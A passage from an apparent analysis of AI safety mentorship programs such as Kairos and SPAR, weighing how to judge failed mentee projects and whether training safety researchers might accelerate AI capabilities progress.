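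A project can fail through bad luck, so programs should be slow to turn away a former mentee because of one failure. A mentee who enjoyed the work should try again with another mentor before giving up. Organizers can put more weight on the combined results of several projects. If five teams in a row fail under the same mentor, bad luck is no longer a very good explanation.

### Could trainees speed up AI development?

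A program could succeed on every measure discussed so far and still do harm if its trainees help AI companies build more powerful systems sooner. In the exchange below Kairos's announcement, the two sides partly answered different questions.

Kairos's defender argued that so few people work on safety compared with capabilities that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it. The defender also thought Kairos's actual ratio was much better than that. The critic asked instead about the absolute effect, and whether training equal numbers of each would speed up or slow down AI progress.

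Suppose there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a program adds ten of each. Safety grows by 10 percent and capabilities by only 1.1 percent, so the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 9 to about 8.3. If companies would have moved at the same speed without the extra safety staff, the defender is right that this is a good trade.

But if progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, as the critic imagined, ten more safety researchers would let companies put 90 more capabilities researchers to work, and progress would speed up by 10 percent. The ratio would still be nine to one. More people would work on safety, but they would have less time before powerful systems arrived.

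The critic's version is too strict to be literally true, since companies can release a system that nobody has made very safe. But the problem remains if a new safety researcher even partly removes an obstacle to releasing the next model, because some of their work then goes toward releasing it sooner. How much probably depends on the job. Someone who tests models for a government is unlikely to help a company release one sooner, while someone who makes a company's models follow instructions more reliably may make them both safer and easier to sell.

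Kairos could narrow the disagreement by sorting its 80 people by employer and type of work. The critic thought some of Kairos's other programs were more straightforwardly good, but didn't know how much of the $50 million would go to them. SPAR could also ask former mentees each year whether they work on safety, capabilities or both, and publish the totals. If many who start in safety have moved to capabilities three years later, SPAR should change which projects it accepts and what it tells mentees about jobs at AI companies.
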